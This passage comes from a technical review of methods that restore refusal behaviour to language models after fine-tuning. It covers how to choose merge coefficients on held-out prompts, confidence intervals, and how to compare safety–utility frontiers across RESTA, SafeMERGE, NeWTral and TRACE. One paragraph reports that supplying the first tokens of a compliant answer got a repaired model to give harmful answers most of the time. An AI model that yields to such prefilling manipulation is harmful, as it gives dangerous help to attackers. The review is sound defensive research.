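The 80% also wasn't entirely new data. Djuhera and colleagues had apparently already used all the prompts to choose the safe model and the type of averaging, and they report a new value only for the threshold in this check. Any chance gains from those earlier choices would still be in the held-out score. The main and held-out scores also share four-fifths of their prompts and use almost the same threshold, so they should agree closely even if both are too good.

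Their experiments with telecommunications data better test whether the settings depend on the quirks of one fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned the same four models on three new datasets, keeping the thresholds from the earlier experiments and a fine-tuned share of 0.7. The repaired Llama-3.1 models complied with 8.7%, 8.2% and 8.5% of DirectHarm requests, close to the 8.8% for GSM8K, so the settings don't seem specific to one fine-tuned model. But the harmful prompts were the same as before, so this result can't rule out luck with those prompts.

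### How the six groups compare

| Paper | Coefficient or setting | Data used to choose it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | For image models, the highest of 21 values that keeps 95% of control accuracy | Held-out validation data | No luck from the test data in the choice, but the rule assumes that a larger coefficient always works better |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | γ = 0.5 for all ten models | Not stated; the one published sweep used a test set, CATQA | Little selection bias, but a poor fit for some models |
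| Hazra and colleagues | γ between 2 and 3, keeping 10% of entries | Not stated for γ; probably DangerousQA, a test set, for the 10% | Readers can't reproduce γ exactly or rule out selection bias |
| Farn and colleagues | One of nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9 | Task validation data, though they describe no split for code | No selection bias in the safety scores, but the chosen λ may leave harmful compliance that another value would remove |
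| Zhou and colleagues | Entropy threshold 0.9 and α = 1.5, where stated | Not stated | The choice is unexplained, though refusal rates near 100% leave little room for bias |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Similarity threshold of 0.65 to 0.75 and fine-tuned share of 0.7 or 0.8 | The test sets, with one check on a 20% split | Harmful compliance may look one or two points too low, which matters mainly for close comparisons |

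## Choosing a coefficient on separate data

Choosing γ soundly takes only a little more work than tuning it on the test set. The developer needs three separate sets of harmful prompts: one for building the safety vector, one for choosing γ and one for reporting the result. The developer also has to set limits on lost accuracy and over-refusal before running the sweep.

### Three sets of prompts

A safety repair has a building set as well as the selection and test sets. The building set contains the harmful questions used to train the unaligned copy. Task questions and the harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal also need a selection set and a test set.

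A repair may work unusually well on the questions used to build the vector. If the selection set includes those questions, harmful compliance could seem to fall at a lower γ than it does on other requests, and the developer would choose too small a value. The selection prompts should also resemble users' requests and be in the languages they will use. In the RESTA experiments, the same γ left about twice as much harmful compliance in Vietnamese as in English.

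Lists of prompts often contain the same request in different words, so splitting one at random isn't enough to keep the two sets separate. Exact copies are easy to remove after converting the text to lower case and deleting the punctuation. To find rewordings, one can use an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a vector, and flag the pairs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Someone should then read the flagged pairs, since any similarity cut-off is arbitrary and two prompts can share most of their words but ask for different things.

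All versions of a request should go into the same set. If the test set is a published benchmark, it is better to delete duplicates from the building and selection sets, so the result stays comparable with results in other papers.

### Limits first, then the sweep

Before looking at any results, the developer writes down how much task accuracy the model may lose in the repair and how many harmless requests it may refuse. Someone who has already seen the curves can always choose limits that allow the coefficient they prefer. The right limits depend on how the model will be used. A maths tutor rarely gets questions that sound dangerous, so a higher over-refusal rate is acceptable for it than for a medical assistant.

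A limit on garbled or repetitive answers is worth adding. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging them for alignment can cause such answers even when overall performance seems to improve.

The first sweep can be coarse, for example from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If the best setting is the largest or smallest one tested, the sweep should go further in that direction. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, used task arithmetic to merge 24 image classifiers, with coefficients from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy was highest at 0.1, at 62.9%, and fell to 13.6% at 0.4. Plain averaging, which is the same as task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1/24 (about 0.04), scored 63.2%. The best coefficient was therefore below the range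 they swept.

A second, finer sweep tests coefficients in the gap between the last setting that meets the limits and the first that breaks them. It is useful only if harmful compliance changes a lot across that gap. Each extra setting also makes the choice more likely to reflect chance, although the selection bias of a point or two affects only the selection score if the test set is separate.

### Choosing among the settings that remain

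The simplest rule is to choose the setting with the lowest harmful compliance among those within the limits. The alternative is the one-standard-error rule, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces to 1984 work by Breiman and colleagues. This rule takes the standard error of the best score and chooses the simplest model whose score is within that distance of the best. For a safety repair, the natural equivalent of the simplest model is the one with the smallest γ, because it changes the weights least and so risks less damage to unmeasured abilities.

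The rule allows slightly more measured harm in return for a smaller edit. If a harmful answer would be very damaging, the coefficient with the lowest measured rate of harm is probably the better choice. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) describes the threshold of one standard error as a convention and compares it with a one-sided 5% significance test, which would put the threshold at about 1.6 standard errors.

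The original rule also does not account for every candidate being scored on the same data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem in nuclear physics, where the task was to choose how many resonances (peaks) to fit to a set of measurements. The original rule chose far too few, while a modified version that accounts for the shared data came close to the true number. A sweep of γ also uses the same prompts for every setting, so the rule should use the standard error of the difference between two settings.

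### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer repairs a maths model, allowing it to lose at most 2 points of accuracy and to refuse at most 8% of harmless requests. The selection set has 200 harmful prompts.

| γ | Harmful compliance | Task accuracy | Over-refusal | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 77% | 3% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 15% | 76.5% | 4% | Yes |
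| 0.5 | 8% | 75.5% | 6% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 5% | 72% | 11% | No |
| 1 | 4% | 64% | 22% | No |

Among the three settings within the limits, γ = 0.5 has the lowest harmful compliance, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. The rate at γ = 0.25 is 15%, which is far more than one standard error higher, so the one-standard-error rule also gives γ = 0.5.

A finer sweep wouldn't help much here. A smooth curve through the accuracy figures reaches the 75% limit at a γ of about 0.55, where harmful compliance would be roughly 7.4%. That would be about one fewer harmful answer in 200.

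Other limits can lead to a different choice:

| Accuracy the repair may cost | Highest over-refusal allowed | Chosen γ | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 0.25 | 15% |
| 2 points | 8% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 5 points | 8% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 5 points | 12% | 0.75 | 5% |

Raising the allowed accuracy loss from 2 points to 5 does not by itself change the chosen coefficient, because over-refusal still rules out γ = 0.75. A developer who measured only accuracy would have moved to 0.75 and almost doubled the rate of needless refusals without noticing.

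Suppose the limits were so loose that every setting passed. The lowest rate would be 4%, at γ = 1, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The original one-standard-error rule would choose γ = 0.75, which has a rate 1 point higher. But if the model at 0.75 answers the same 8 harmful requests as the model at 1, plus two more, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points. The 1-point difference exceeds this, so the modified rule would keep γ = 1. Few people would give up 8 points of accuracy to prevent two harmful answers, so a rule based on harmful compliance alone still needs sensible limits.

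The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Suppose the model is tested on 1,000 maths problems, and raising γ from 0 to 0.5 makes it fail 35 that it used to solve and solve 20 that it used to fail. The loss is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 3 points. If the loss must stay below 2 points, the developer should either test more problems or require the whole interval to lie below 2, which would rule out γ = 0.5.

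With γ fixed at 0.5, the developer runs the test set once. The model gives harmful answers to 36 of 400 new prompts, which is 9%. The Wilson interval shows how far chance could have moved this figure. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.09 and n = 400, this gives about 6.6% to 12.2%. The Wilson interval suits low rates better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors", which has zero width when a model gives no harmful answers. The Wilson interval accounts only for chance in which prompts are in the test, not for a judge's mistakes or for users whose requests are quite different from those in the test.

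The developer should report the 9% from the test prompts, not the 8% from the selection set, along with accuracy and over-refusal, each measured on its own test set. If 9% is unacceptable, the developer can choose another γ but must then find new test prompts, because reusing the same 400 would turn them into selection data.

### When harmful prompts are scarce

With only 100 harmful prompts left after building the vector, an even split puts 50 in each set. If the true rate of harmful answers is 8%, the standard error on 50 prompts is 3.8 percentage points. Even finding no harmful answers in 50 is weak evidence that the true rate is low, because the 95% Wilson interval extends to 7.1%.

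Cross-validation makes better use of the prompts. The developer divides the 100 prompts into five groups of 20, chooses γ on four of them, and records the harmful-compliance rate at that γ on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each group has been used as the test set, so all 100 prompts are tested and none influences the choice of the γ used to score it. This needs no extra answers from the model because the developer already has a label for every prompt at every γ.

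The final choice of γ then uses all 100 prompts. The cross-validated rate describes the selection procedure rather than the final γ, since the five rounds may have chosen different values. If they did, the data are too noisy to support a precise choice.

A developer can also choose γ without harmful prompts by taking the largest value within the accuracy and over-refusal limits. Ilharco and colleagues used a similar rule for image models. As with their rule, the largest γ may not be the safest, but every harmful prompt remains available for the test. In the worked example, this method also gives 0.5. Alternatively, a developer could fix γ in advance from a similar earlier repair, matching the relative step, and use all the prompts to test it.

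### Do settings carry over to other data?

Choosing γ carefully on one dataset helps little if other data favour a different value. Tam and colleagues studied a related question for merging in general, with eight methods and no safety tests. They compared scores on held-in tasks, which the original models had trained on, with scores on new combinations. A new combination could be photographs of fruit when the training images were quick drawings, or answering questions in another language after training on that task only in English.

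As they varied each method's settings, scores on held-in and new tasks tended to rise and fall together. They concluded that it is safe to tune on held-in data for performance on new tasks. With TIES on images, for example, held-in accuracy was highest at a coefficient of 0.4, where accuracy on new combinations was 60.7%, 0.2 points below its best.

TIES did the opposite on the language tasks:

| TIES coefficient | Held-in score | Score on new combinations |
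|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.0 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 46.2 | 23.2 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

Someone tuning on held-in data would have chosen 1.0, the worst of the ten values for new combinations. Across all ten values, the published held-in scores and the scores on new combinations correlate at about −0.6. "Safe" is therefore too strong, at least for models that have to work in several languages. The main finding still suggests that a reasonable γ for one set of harmful prompts will often be reasonable for another, which is encouraging for safety repair.

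### Optimising merge weights with safety data

Some methods search for the merge weights automatically. An optimiser proposes weights, builds the merged model, scores it on a set of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the score. If the examples cover only the task, refusing harmful requests does not improve the score.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, optimise the merging weights to preserve safety along with other skills. They generate synthetic examples of harmful requests and domain questions, and use both in the optimisation.

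This removes the manual sweep, but someone still has to decide how much safety counts relative to the task, either through an explicit weight or through the mix of examples. In the invented sweep above, suppose the optimiser minimises

harmful compliance + w × points of accuracy lost

With w = 1, the total is 9.5 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.75, so the optimiser selects 0.5, which has the lower total. With w = 0.5, the totals are 8.75 and 7.5, so it selects 0.75, where the model refuses 11% of harmless requests. Over-refusal affects the choice only if the score includes it. The user must also choose the synthetic data, the number of examples and the optimiser's settings.

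*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticises this kind of repair because the evidence of safety comes from a classifier's labels on answers to fixed prompts, which tends to overstate how well a model withstands attackers who adapt to it. The paper also criticises the need to repeat the optimisation for every new merge.

### Curvature-aware restoration

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, build the limit on task damage into the repair itself. They make harmful text less probable for as long as the task loss stays within a fixed margin:

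maximise the loss on harmful examples, subject to task loss ≤ task loss before the repair + ε

The default ε is 0.1. If the loss is an average per token, a rise of 0.1 means the model gives the correct tokens about 10% less probability.

To use that margin well, the method favours directions in which the task loss curves gently, those with a small b in the earlier expansion. Suppose two weights affect the loss on harmful text equally, but the task loss curves ten times as sharply along one of them. Dividing each weight's gradient by its curvature makes the repair move mostly along the other. For the same effect on harmful text, this raises the task loss about a third as much as moving both weights equally would.

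Computing the full curvature of a model with billions of weights is impractical, so Bach and colleagues approximate it and edit only the LoRA weights. They estimate the curvature partly from 256 prompts in HEx-PHI and use 50 others to find the direction that makes harmful text less probable. They then test the result on 382 prompts from AdvBench, a collection they did not use to build the edit.

| Model | Harmful compliance: aligned / fine-tuned / repaired | Task loss: fine-tuned / repaired |
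|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% / 25.5% / 3.0% | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% / 24.7% / 1.5% | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% / 21.4% / 0.0% | 1.1 / 1.3 |

The repair removed most of the harm in all three models, but Qwen's task loss rose by about 0.2, twice the allowed margin. This may be because the table shows loss on test questions, while the margin applies to the examples used in the repair. The practical version of the method also drops the strict constraint and relies on small steps to stay near it. A developer therefore still has to measure the task damage.

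The repaired Llama-3.1 was also easier to manipulate than one would expect from these figures. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the model gave a harmful answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the fine-tuned model and 47.4% for the aligned one. They didn't measure over-refusal.

The method has no γ, but the user still has to choose ε, the step size, the strength of a penalty that shrinks the weights, the largest step allowed when estimating the curvature, and the number of rounds (Bach and colleagues used three). They set the step size, which works much like γ, with "a fixed multiplier or small grid search" and don't name the data for that search, so a careful user would still need a selection set.

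### A learned correction for each adapter

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, train a neural network to repair LoRA adapters, which are updates that people can download separately from the model. The network takes an adapter's weights and outputs corrected ones. To train it, they made pairs of adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one adapter in each pair only on the field's data and the other on the same data mixed with safety examples. The network learns to turn the first into the second.

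Their system, NeWTral, blends a cautious network that makes small changes with an aggressive one that makes large changes. For each weight matrix, a third network called a router sets the share g:

corrected = (1 − g) × cautious output + g × aggressive output

Across seven models, average attack success fell from about 70% to 13% after the correction, and the adapters kept about 88% of their knowledge. The 88% averages two measures of how similar the answers are before and after the correction, and is not the share of correct answers. Accuracy on questions from the eight fields fell by 3.7 points on average.

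The aggressive network used alone shows how a safety score can mislead. It also cut attack success sharply, but accuracy fell by 23 points. Arazzi and colleagues found that this happened because the network turned every adapter into nearly the same one. Adapters trained with safety data for different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.085, so they pointed in very different directions. After the aggressive correction, the similarity was 0.909. Medical and legal adapters had become almost interchangeable, and were safer because they had lost their expertise. The training objective probably encouraged this, because a network that minimises the average error can do fairly well by always predicting something close to the average safe adapter.

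In the same experiments, the change that made one field's adapter safe was almost unrelated to the change that worked for another, with an average cosine of 0.028. This could mean that adding one safety vector to every fine-tuned model won't work well, whatever the γ. But each adapter came from its own training run, and random differences between runs would also push the cosine towards zero. Arazzi and colleagues also started from pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, so they were adding safety rather than restoring it.

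The correction was weaker on adapters made by other people. On 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve improved, and the other two became more harmful, by 4 and 6 percentage points.

A user of NeWTral has no coefficient to set and no way to ask for more or less safety. Whoever trains the system makes that choice through the router's training objective. The objective penalises distance from the cautious output and distance from the safe adapter equally, which makes g half as large as the value that would come closest to the safe adapter. Weighting distance from the safe adapter three times as heavily as distance from the cautious output would make g three-quarters of that value. The trainer also has to choose the safety data, the size of the networks and how long to train them, and has to train a new set of networks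 for each base model.

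## Comparing the frontiers of two methods

One repair method is better than another if it leaves the model more accurate at the same harmful-compliance rate, or safer at the same accuracy, across the range of settings a developer would accept. Testing this requires plotting accuracy against harmful compliance for each method over that range. Many papers instead report one setting per method, so which method looks better can depend on the settings chosen.

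Here are two invented repairs, A and B, tested at three strengths on the same fine-tuned model:

| Strength | A: harmful compliance | A: accuracy | B: harmful compliance | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Weak | 18% | 67.5% | 12% | 68% |
| Medium | 10% | 65% | 9% | 60% |
| Strong | 5% | 55% | 8% | 50% |

B does better than A on both measures at the weak settings, but worse on both at the strong settings. A paper that tested only the weak or only the strong settings would be right about the two points it compared, but those points couldn't show that one method's curve lies above the other's.

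The curves can be compared by fixing one measure and reading off the other, with straight lines drawn between neighbouring settings. At 68% accuracy, the model complies with 12% of harmful requests under B and about 20% under A. At 60% accuracy, the rates are 9% under B and 7.5% under A. The curves cross, so B is better for a developer who will accept losing 2 points of accuracy, and A for one who will accept losing 10.

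A developer could reach any point on the straight line between two tested settings by sending a randomly chosen share of requests to one model and the rest to the other. This requires running two models, but it means the method can do at least as well as the line between those settings. There is no similar guarantee for settings stronger than the strongest one tested.

The plot should show accuracy against harmful compliance, not against the coefficient, because γ = 0.5 in one method isn't comparable to a threshold of 0.5 in another. Over-refusal should also be about equal at the points compared.

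Both methods also need equal tuning, with the same selection data, the same limits and a similar number of settings. A company that repairs thousands of customers' models can't tune each one, so a fair test for that use applies each method at a single fixed setting chosen on other models.

### Variation between training runs

When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with a new random seed, harmful compliance typically changed by about 5 points. A 3-point lead on one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that one repair method is generally better than another.

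Published error bars often leave out variation between training runs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three ways of restoring safety to a small reasoning model, with eight answers to each harmful prompt. Its confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the prompts at random and recalculates the rates. Each resample keeps all the models' answers to a prompt together, as a comparison on shared prompts should. But the experiment used one training seed per model, so the intervals apply only to those trained models, as the paper says.

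The three methods also used different amounts of training data. Two used 30 prompts, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, used 1,000 because smaller sets hadn't worked as well. The paper therefore calls the GRPO comparison "practical but not optimizer-isolated". It shows which combination of method and data worked better, but the ranking might change if the methods had equal data.

A better design repeats the fine-tuning with several seeds, applies both repairs to every resulting model, and takes the difference within each. Suppose that over five seeds, at 68% accuracy, B is safer than A by 4, 1, 6, −1 and 5 points. The average is 3 points and the standard deviation is 2.9, so the standard error is

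2.9 ÷ √5 ≈ 1.3 points

With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from −0.6 to 6.6. B is probably safer, but running only the third seed would have shown a 6-point lead with no measure of its uncertainty. The unaligned copy also comes from a random training run, so retraining it for each seed is worthwhile too.

### RESTA at γ = 1

Later papers often use RESTA as a baseline, and their treatment of it varies. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout and noted that tuning γ for each task could give a better balance of performance and safety. Zhou and colleagues ran RESTA at γ = 1, twice the original value, and reported no sweep of γ, though they swept both settings of their own method, LSSF. Their RESTA implementation also applied DARE, but they don't give the drop rate.

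The task score below is accuracy for the two classification tasks and BLEU for the medical one.

| Task and model | Task score: fine-tuned / RESTA / LSSF | AdvBench refusals: fine-tuned / RESTA / LSSF |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 9% / 99% / 100% |
| AG's News, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 / 0.69 / 0.85 | 4% / 51% / 100% |
| Yahoo Answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.68 | 20% / 94% / 100% |
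| Yahoo Answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.64 | 4% / 33% / 100% |
| Medical answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 / 0.34 / 0.42 | 21% / 99% / 99% |
| Medical answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 / 0.18 / 0.42 | 11% / 91% / 99% |

On Yahoo Answers, γ = 1 worked very badly for Llama-3.1. The repaired model scored 0.25, when guessing among the ten categories would score about 0.10, and it still failed to refuse two-thirds of the AdvBench requests. For Qwen2.5, the same γ lowered accuracy by 5 points and raised refusals from 20% to 94%. On AG's News, it didn't reduce Qwen's accuracy and nearly matched LSSF. So γ = 1 isn't too large for every model, and the difference may come partly from the lengths of the two safety vectors, which Zhou and colleagues don't report.

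A γ above 0.5 may be justified here. Zhou and colleagues apparently mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, and their models refused only 4% to 21% of AdvBench requests before any repair. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' algebra, a model that has lost more safety has a larger k and needs a larger γ.

LSSF is probably better than RESTA in these tests. Its models refused at least 99% of AdvBench requests and lost at most 0.02 on the task score, so even a perfectly tuned RESTA could barely have improved on them. The size of the gap is less certain. A smaller γ would probably have restored much of Llama-3.1's accuracy on Yahoo Answers, but its effect on refusals is harder to guess. If refusals rise steadily with γ, every value below 1 would leave AdvBench refusals under 33%, and RESTA would fail on this model at all of them. But refusals might have been higher at 0.5 if γ = 1 was already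 too large. Three more runs, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

### RESTA in the SafeMERGE comparison

Djuhera and colleagues compare SafeMERGE with RESTA on four models and two tasks, GSM8K and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research), again with one setting per method. Their accuracy figures are easier to judge as a share of what fine-tuning achieved:

share of gain lost = (fine-tuned − repaired) ÷ (fine-tuned − aligned)

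For Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K, RESTA's share is (77.0 − 56.3) ÷ (77.0 − 54.6), or 92%.

| Model and task | Accuracy: aligned / fine-tuned / RESTA / SafeMERGE | DirectHarm compliance: RESTA / SafeMERGE | Share of gain lost with RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 22.7 / 27.4 / 24.9 / 27.0 | 7.5% / 7.5% | 52% |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 55.2 / 72.6 / 57.1 / 72.2 | 5.8% / 8.1% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 73.8 / 78.2 / 74.2 / 78.5 | 11.9% / 8.8% | 91% |
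| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 74.4 / 78.8 / 75.7 / 79.0 | 10.3% / 9.1% | 70% |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.4 / 70.1 / 60.7 / 72.9 | 18.8% / 8.2% | 80% |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.6 / 79.6 / 75.8 / 80.3 | 18.5% / 8.5% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 54.6 / 77.0 / 56.3 / 78.4 | 18.3% / 10.1% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 73.2 / 78.8 / 74.2 / 79.5 | 15.7% / 11.1% | 82% |

With Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, SafeMERGE's setting is better than RESTA's on both measures. With Llama-2 on PubMedQA, the RESTA model is much less accurate but complies with fewer harmful requests, so neither setting is better on both measures. The paper's claim that SafeMERGE combines the highest utility with the lowest harmfulness across all models and tasks is therefore too strong.

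SafeMERGE is still the better choice in that case for most purposes. On HEx-PHI, the two repaired models had almost the same rate of harmful compliance, 4.2% and 4.3%, but SafeMERGE's model was 15 points more accurate. On DirectHarm, the models gave about 23 and 32 harmful answers out of 400, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A weaker RESTA setting might have done better. Before repair, this Llama-2 model had 72.6% accuracy and complied with 12.5% of DirectHarm requests. A straight line between that result and RESTA's gives 62.4% accuracy at SafeMERGE's compliance rate of 8.1%. RESTA's real curve probably lies above that line, because the first steps of a repair tend to sacrifice little accuracy. But to match SafeMERGE, RESTA would have to reduce harmful compliance by 4.4 points while losing only 0.4 points of accuracy.

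Djuhera and colleagues chose a γ of 0.5 for RESTA, at the edge of the range they tried, and an appendix plots the results only for Qwen-2. For Qwen-2 on PubMedQA, RESTA at this setting lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and raised compliance on HEx-PHI from 13.2% to 14.8%. That increase is only about five harmful answers, but the model did better on both measures without RESTA. On DirectHarm, however, RESTA reduced compliance from 26.0% to 18.5%.

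The appendix also reports that plain merging kept accuracy close to the fine-tuned model's, while merging with DARE produced a safer but less accurate model. RESTA's accuracy in the main table is far from the fine-tuned model's, so those scores may come from the DARE version, though the paper doesn't specify this. If they do, the plain version would add higher-accuracy points to RESTA's curve that are missing from the main table.

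The paper also doesn't specify which safety vector it used. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't get the original harmful training data, so they trained unaligned copies on two other sets, AdvBench and HarmfulQA. The Llama-2 copy trained on AdvBench complied with 38.3% of DirectHarm requests, and the one trained on HarmfulQA complied with 94.0%. Two vectors that different are unlikely to have the same effect at γ = 0.5.

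One of the SafeMERGE experiments nearly replicates a test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who also trained Llama-2 on GSM8K with LoRA and repaired it at γ = 0.5. Accuracy in their test stayed at 26.4%, whereas the same combination lost half the gain from fine-tuning in the SafeMERGE experiment. The rebuilt safety vector may have been longer. The software may also explain the difference, because Djuhera and colleagues merged the adapters with the PEFT library, where some options merge the A and B matrices separately. The table measures Djuhera and colleagues' version of RESTA, and the original might have scored better.

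Weight averaging also did worse in Djuhera and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. Farn and colleagues tuned λ on validation data, and averaging mostly improved their models' task scores. Djuhera and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 for their version, and it lowered accuracy in all eight cases. The tasks also differ, so tuning may not fully explain the gap.

### Reporting a baseline's best setting

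Xia (2026) treats baselines more generously in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, a study of merging that includes no safety tests. The method, JNSP, combines models trained on different tasks by removing from each task vector the part that lies in the directions the other tasks use most, then adding up what remains. For each simpler method with a coefficient, Xia swept the coefficient and reported the score at the best value, "the setting most favourable to the baseline".

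On eight image-classification tasks, JNSP averaged 89.5% accuracy. Task arithmetic reached 75.2% at its best coefficient, 0.2, but only about 60% at 0.5, so using 0.5 for the comparison would have doubled JNSP's lead from 14 points to 29. A poorly chosen coefficient could also have changed the order of the baselines. TIES beat task arithmetic when each used its best coefficient, reaching 77.6%, but at a coefficient of 1.5 it scored 69.4%, below task arithmetic's best.

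Because Xia found each peak on the test images, the baselines' scores are slightly too high and JNSP's lead over them is slightly too small. An error in this direction is safer for a paper that proposes a new method, and with more than 87,000 test images the effect is tiny.

Xia also tuned JNSP, though, choosing its one setting, the number of directions to protect for each task, on the same eight tasks. This hardly matters for JNSP's 12-point lead over TIES, but it does for its 1-point lead over WUDI, another merging method, which scored 88.5%. JNSP leads WUDI with 12 to 20 directions and trails it with 8 (88.0%) or 32 (87.1%).

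On language tasks, by contrast, task arithmetic did better. It scored 59.7 at a coefficient of 0.2, while JNSP, which has no coefficient and so in effect uses 1, scored 31.4. At a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic scored only 39.8. Its lead is therefore about 28 points with the smaller coefficient and about 8 when both methods use 1. Xia points out that the larger figure comes from giving the baseline a scaling that JNSP lacks.

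Sweeping the scaling coefficient can't make up for a weak reimplementation. Xia's version of AlphaMerging, a related method, reached 87.2% after tuning. The original AlphaMerging paper reports 89.9%, which is higher than JNSP's score. The two AlphaMerging figures aren't directly comparable because the original used different trained models and a different test pipeline.

The most accurate setting of a safety repair is rarely the safest, so a comparison should report the baseline's whole safety–utility curve rather than a single best score. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measures these curves for several merging methods. Its own method trains a reusable safety patch in advance. Each round damages a model a little more by training it on harmful and ordinary examples, then adjusts the patch to restore refusals without hurting task performance. It then adds the same patch to every fine-tuned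 version of that model, with no coefficient to tune.

According to Li and colleagues, existing merging methods such as RESTA leave harmful behaviour in place when the repair is weak and reduce task performance more as the repair gets stronger. Testing such a method at only one strength could therefore make it look either ineffective or ruinous. With TRACE, at least 94% of answers were safe in every case in the main results, and accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. Li and colleagues report that TRACE dominates the safety–utility frontier on both models they tested, which is a stronger claim than outperforming other methods at one setting.

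Comparing curves gives better evidence than the other two papers' comparisons of single settings, but these results come from a harder problem, in which users had fine-tuned the models on harmful answers. RESTA's results on this problem were also erratic. It brought Llama-3.1 to 99% safe answers when the model had been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples from one dataset, but left it at 8% when the model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 from another.

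### A checklist for frontier plots

1. Read the axes. Both should measure behaviour, and some papers plot refusals or a safety score, which reverses the good direction.
2. Count the settings behind each method. If there is only one, ignore any line or shading that makes it look like a curve.
3. Find the aligned and unrepaired models. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the fine-tuning gain a repair lost or whether it beat doing nothing.
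4. See whether the chosen setting is the smallest or largest one tried. If it is, the best setting may lie outside the range.
5. Compare the tuning. Look for how many settings each method got, on which data, and by what rule the researchers chose among them.
6. Look up the baseline in its original paper. A much worse score on a similar task may point to a different safety vector, a merging error or an unsuitable γ.
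7. Pick the accuracy you need and compare harmful compliance there. Then do the same at the highest harmful compliance you would accept, and check whether the curves cross in between.
8. Look for over-refusal at the same settings, and for a few sample answers from the strongest one.
9. Find out what the error bars cover. If they cover only the choice of prompts, allow several more points for differences between training runs.

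## Testing the chosen coefficient on unseen harmful prompts

A γ that works on the selection prompts may be too small for other harmful requests. A test set can reveal this only for requests like the ones it contains, which might be new prompts from the same benchmark, prompts from a different benchmark, or requests in another language or professional field.

### Three kinds of unseen prompt

The easiest test is to hold back part of the benchmark used to choose γ, as Djuhera and colleagues did with their 20/80 split. If harmful compliance is about as low on the held-back prompts as on those used to choose γ, the original result wasn't mostly luck. But prompts from one benchmark usually share authors, topics and style, so passing this test is only weak evidence that the model will refuse other kinds of harmful request.

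Passing a different benchmark shows that γ works on more than one list of prompts, but the two benchmarks may cover similar harms. CATQA and HEx-PHI, for example, use the same eleven categories of harm, because Bhardwaj and colleagues took CATQA's categories from a list compiled by Qi and colleagues, who also created HEx-PHI.

Similar results on two benchmarks can fail to predict the result on a third. *HyperSafe* (2026), a study of safety repairs that work while the model runs, compares them with Llama Guard 4, a safety filter. With the filter, the harmful rate was 6.5% on AdvBench and 6.7% on HEx-PHI, but 53.6% on BeaverTails.

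No benchmark is reliably the hardest. Seth and colleagues tested a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. A medical version of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests and 81.5% of AdvBench requests. Some of the gap may come from the judges, since the researchers' software uses a different judge for each benchmark.

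Requests in the users' own language or field are the most relevant to deployment. A high rate of harmful compliance there doesn't necessarily mean that the repair failed, because the aligned model may never have been safe on those requests. It helps to calculate how much of the lost safety came back:

share restored = (fine-tuned rate − repaired rate) ÷ (fine-tuned rate − aligned rate)

Suppose harmful compliance is 20% in the aligned model, 40% after fine-tuning and 25% after the repair. The repair reduced harmful compliance by only 38%, but it reversed 75% of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

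### Overlap in RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues built their safety vector from 100 CATQA questions that a model trained on English Alpaca had answered harmfully, then tested the repair on all 550 CATQA questions. If the repair worked unusually well on those 100, it should look better on CATQA than on other benchmarks.

It doesn't. These are the averages for the five LoRA models, without DARE:

| Benchmark | Before repair | After repair | Reduction | Share restored |
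|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA (overlaps with the vector's data) | 33.6% | 13.2% | 61% | 65% |
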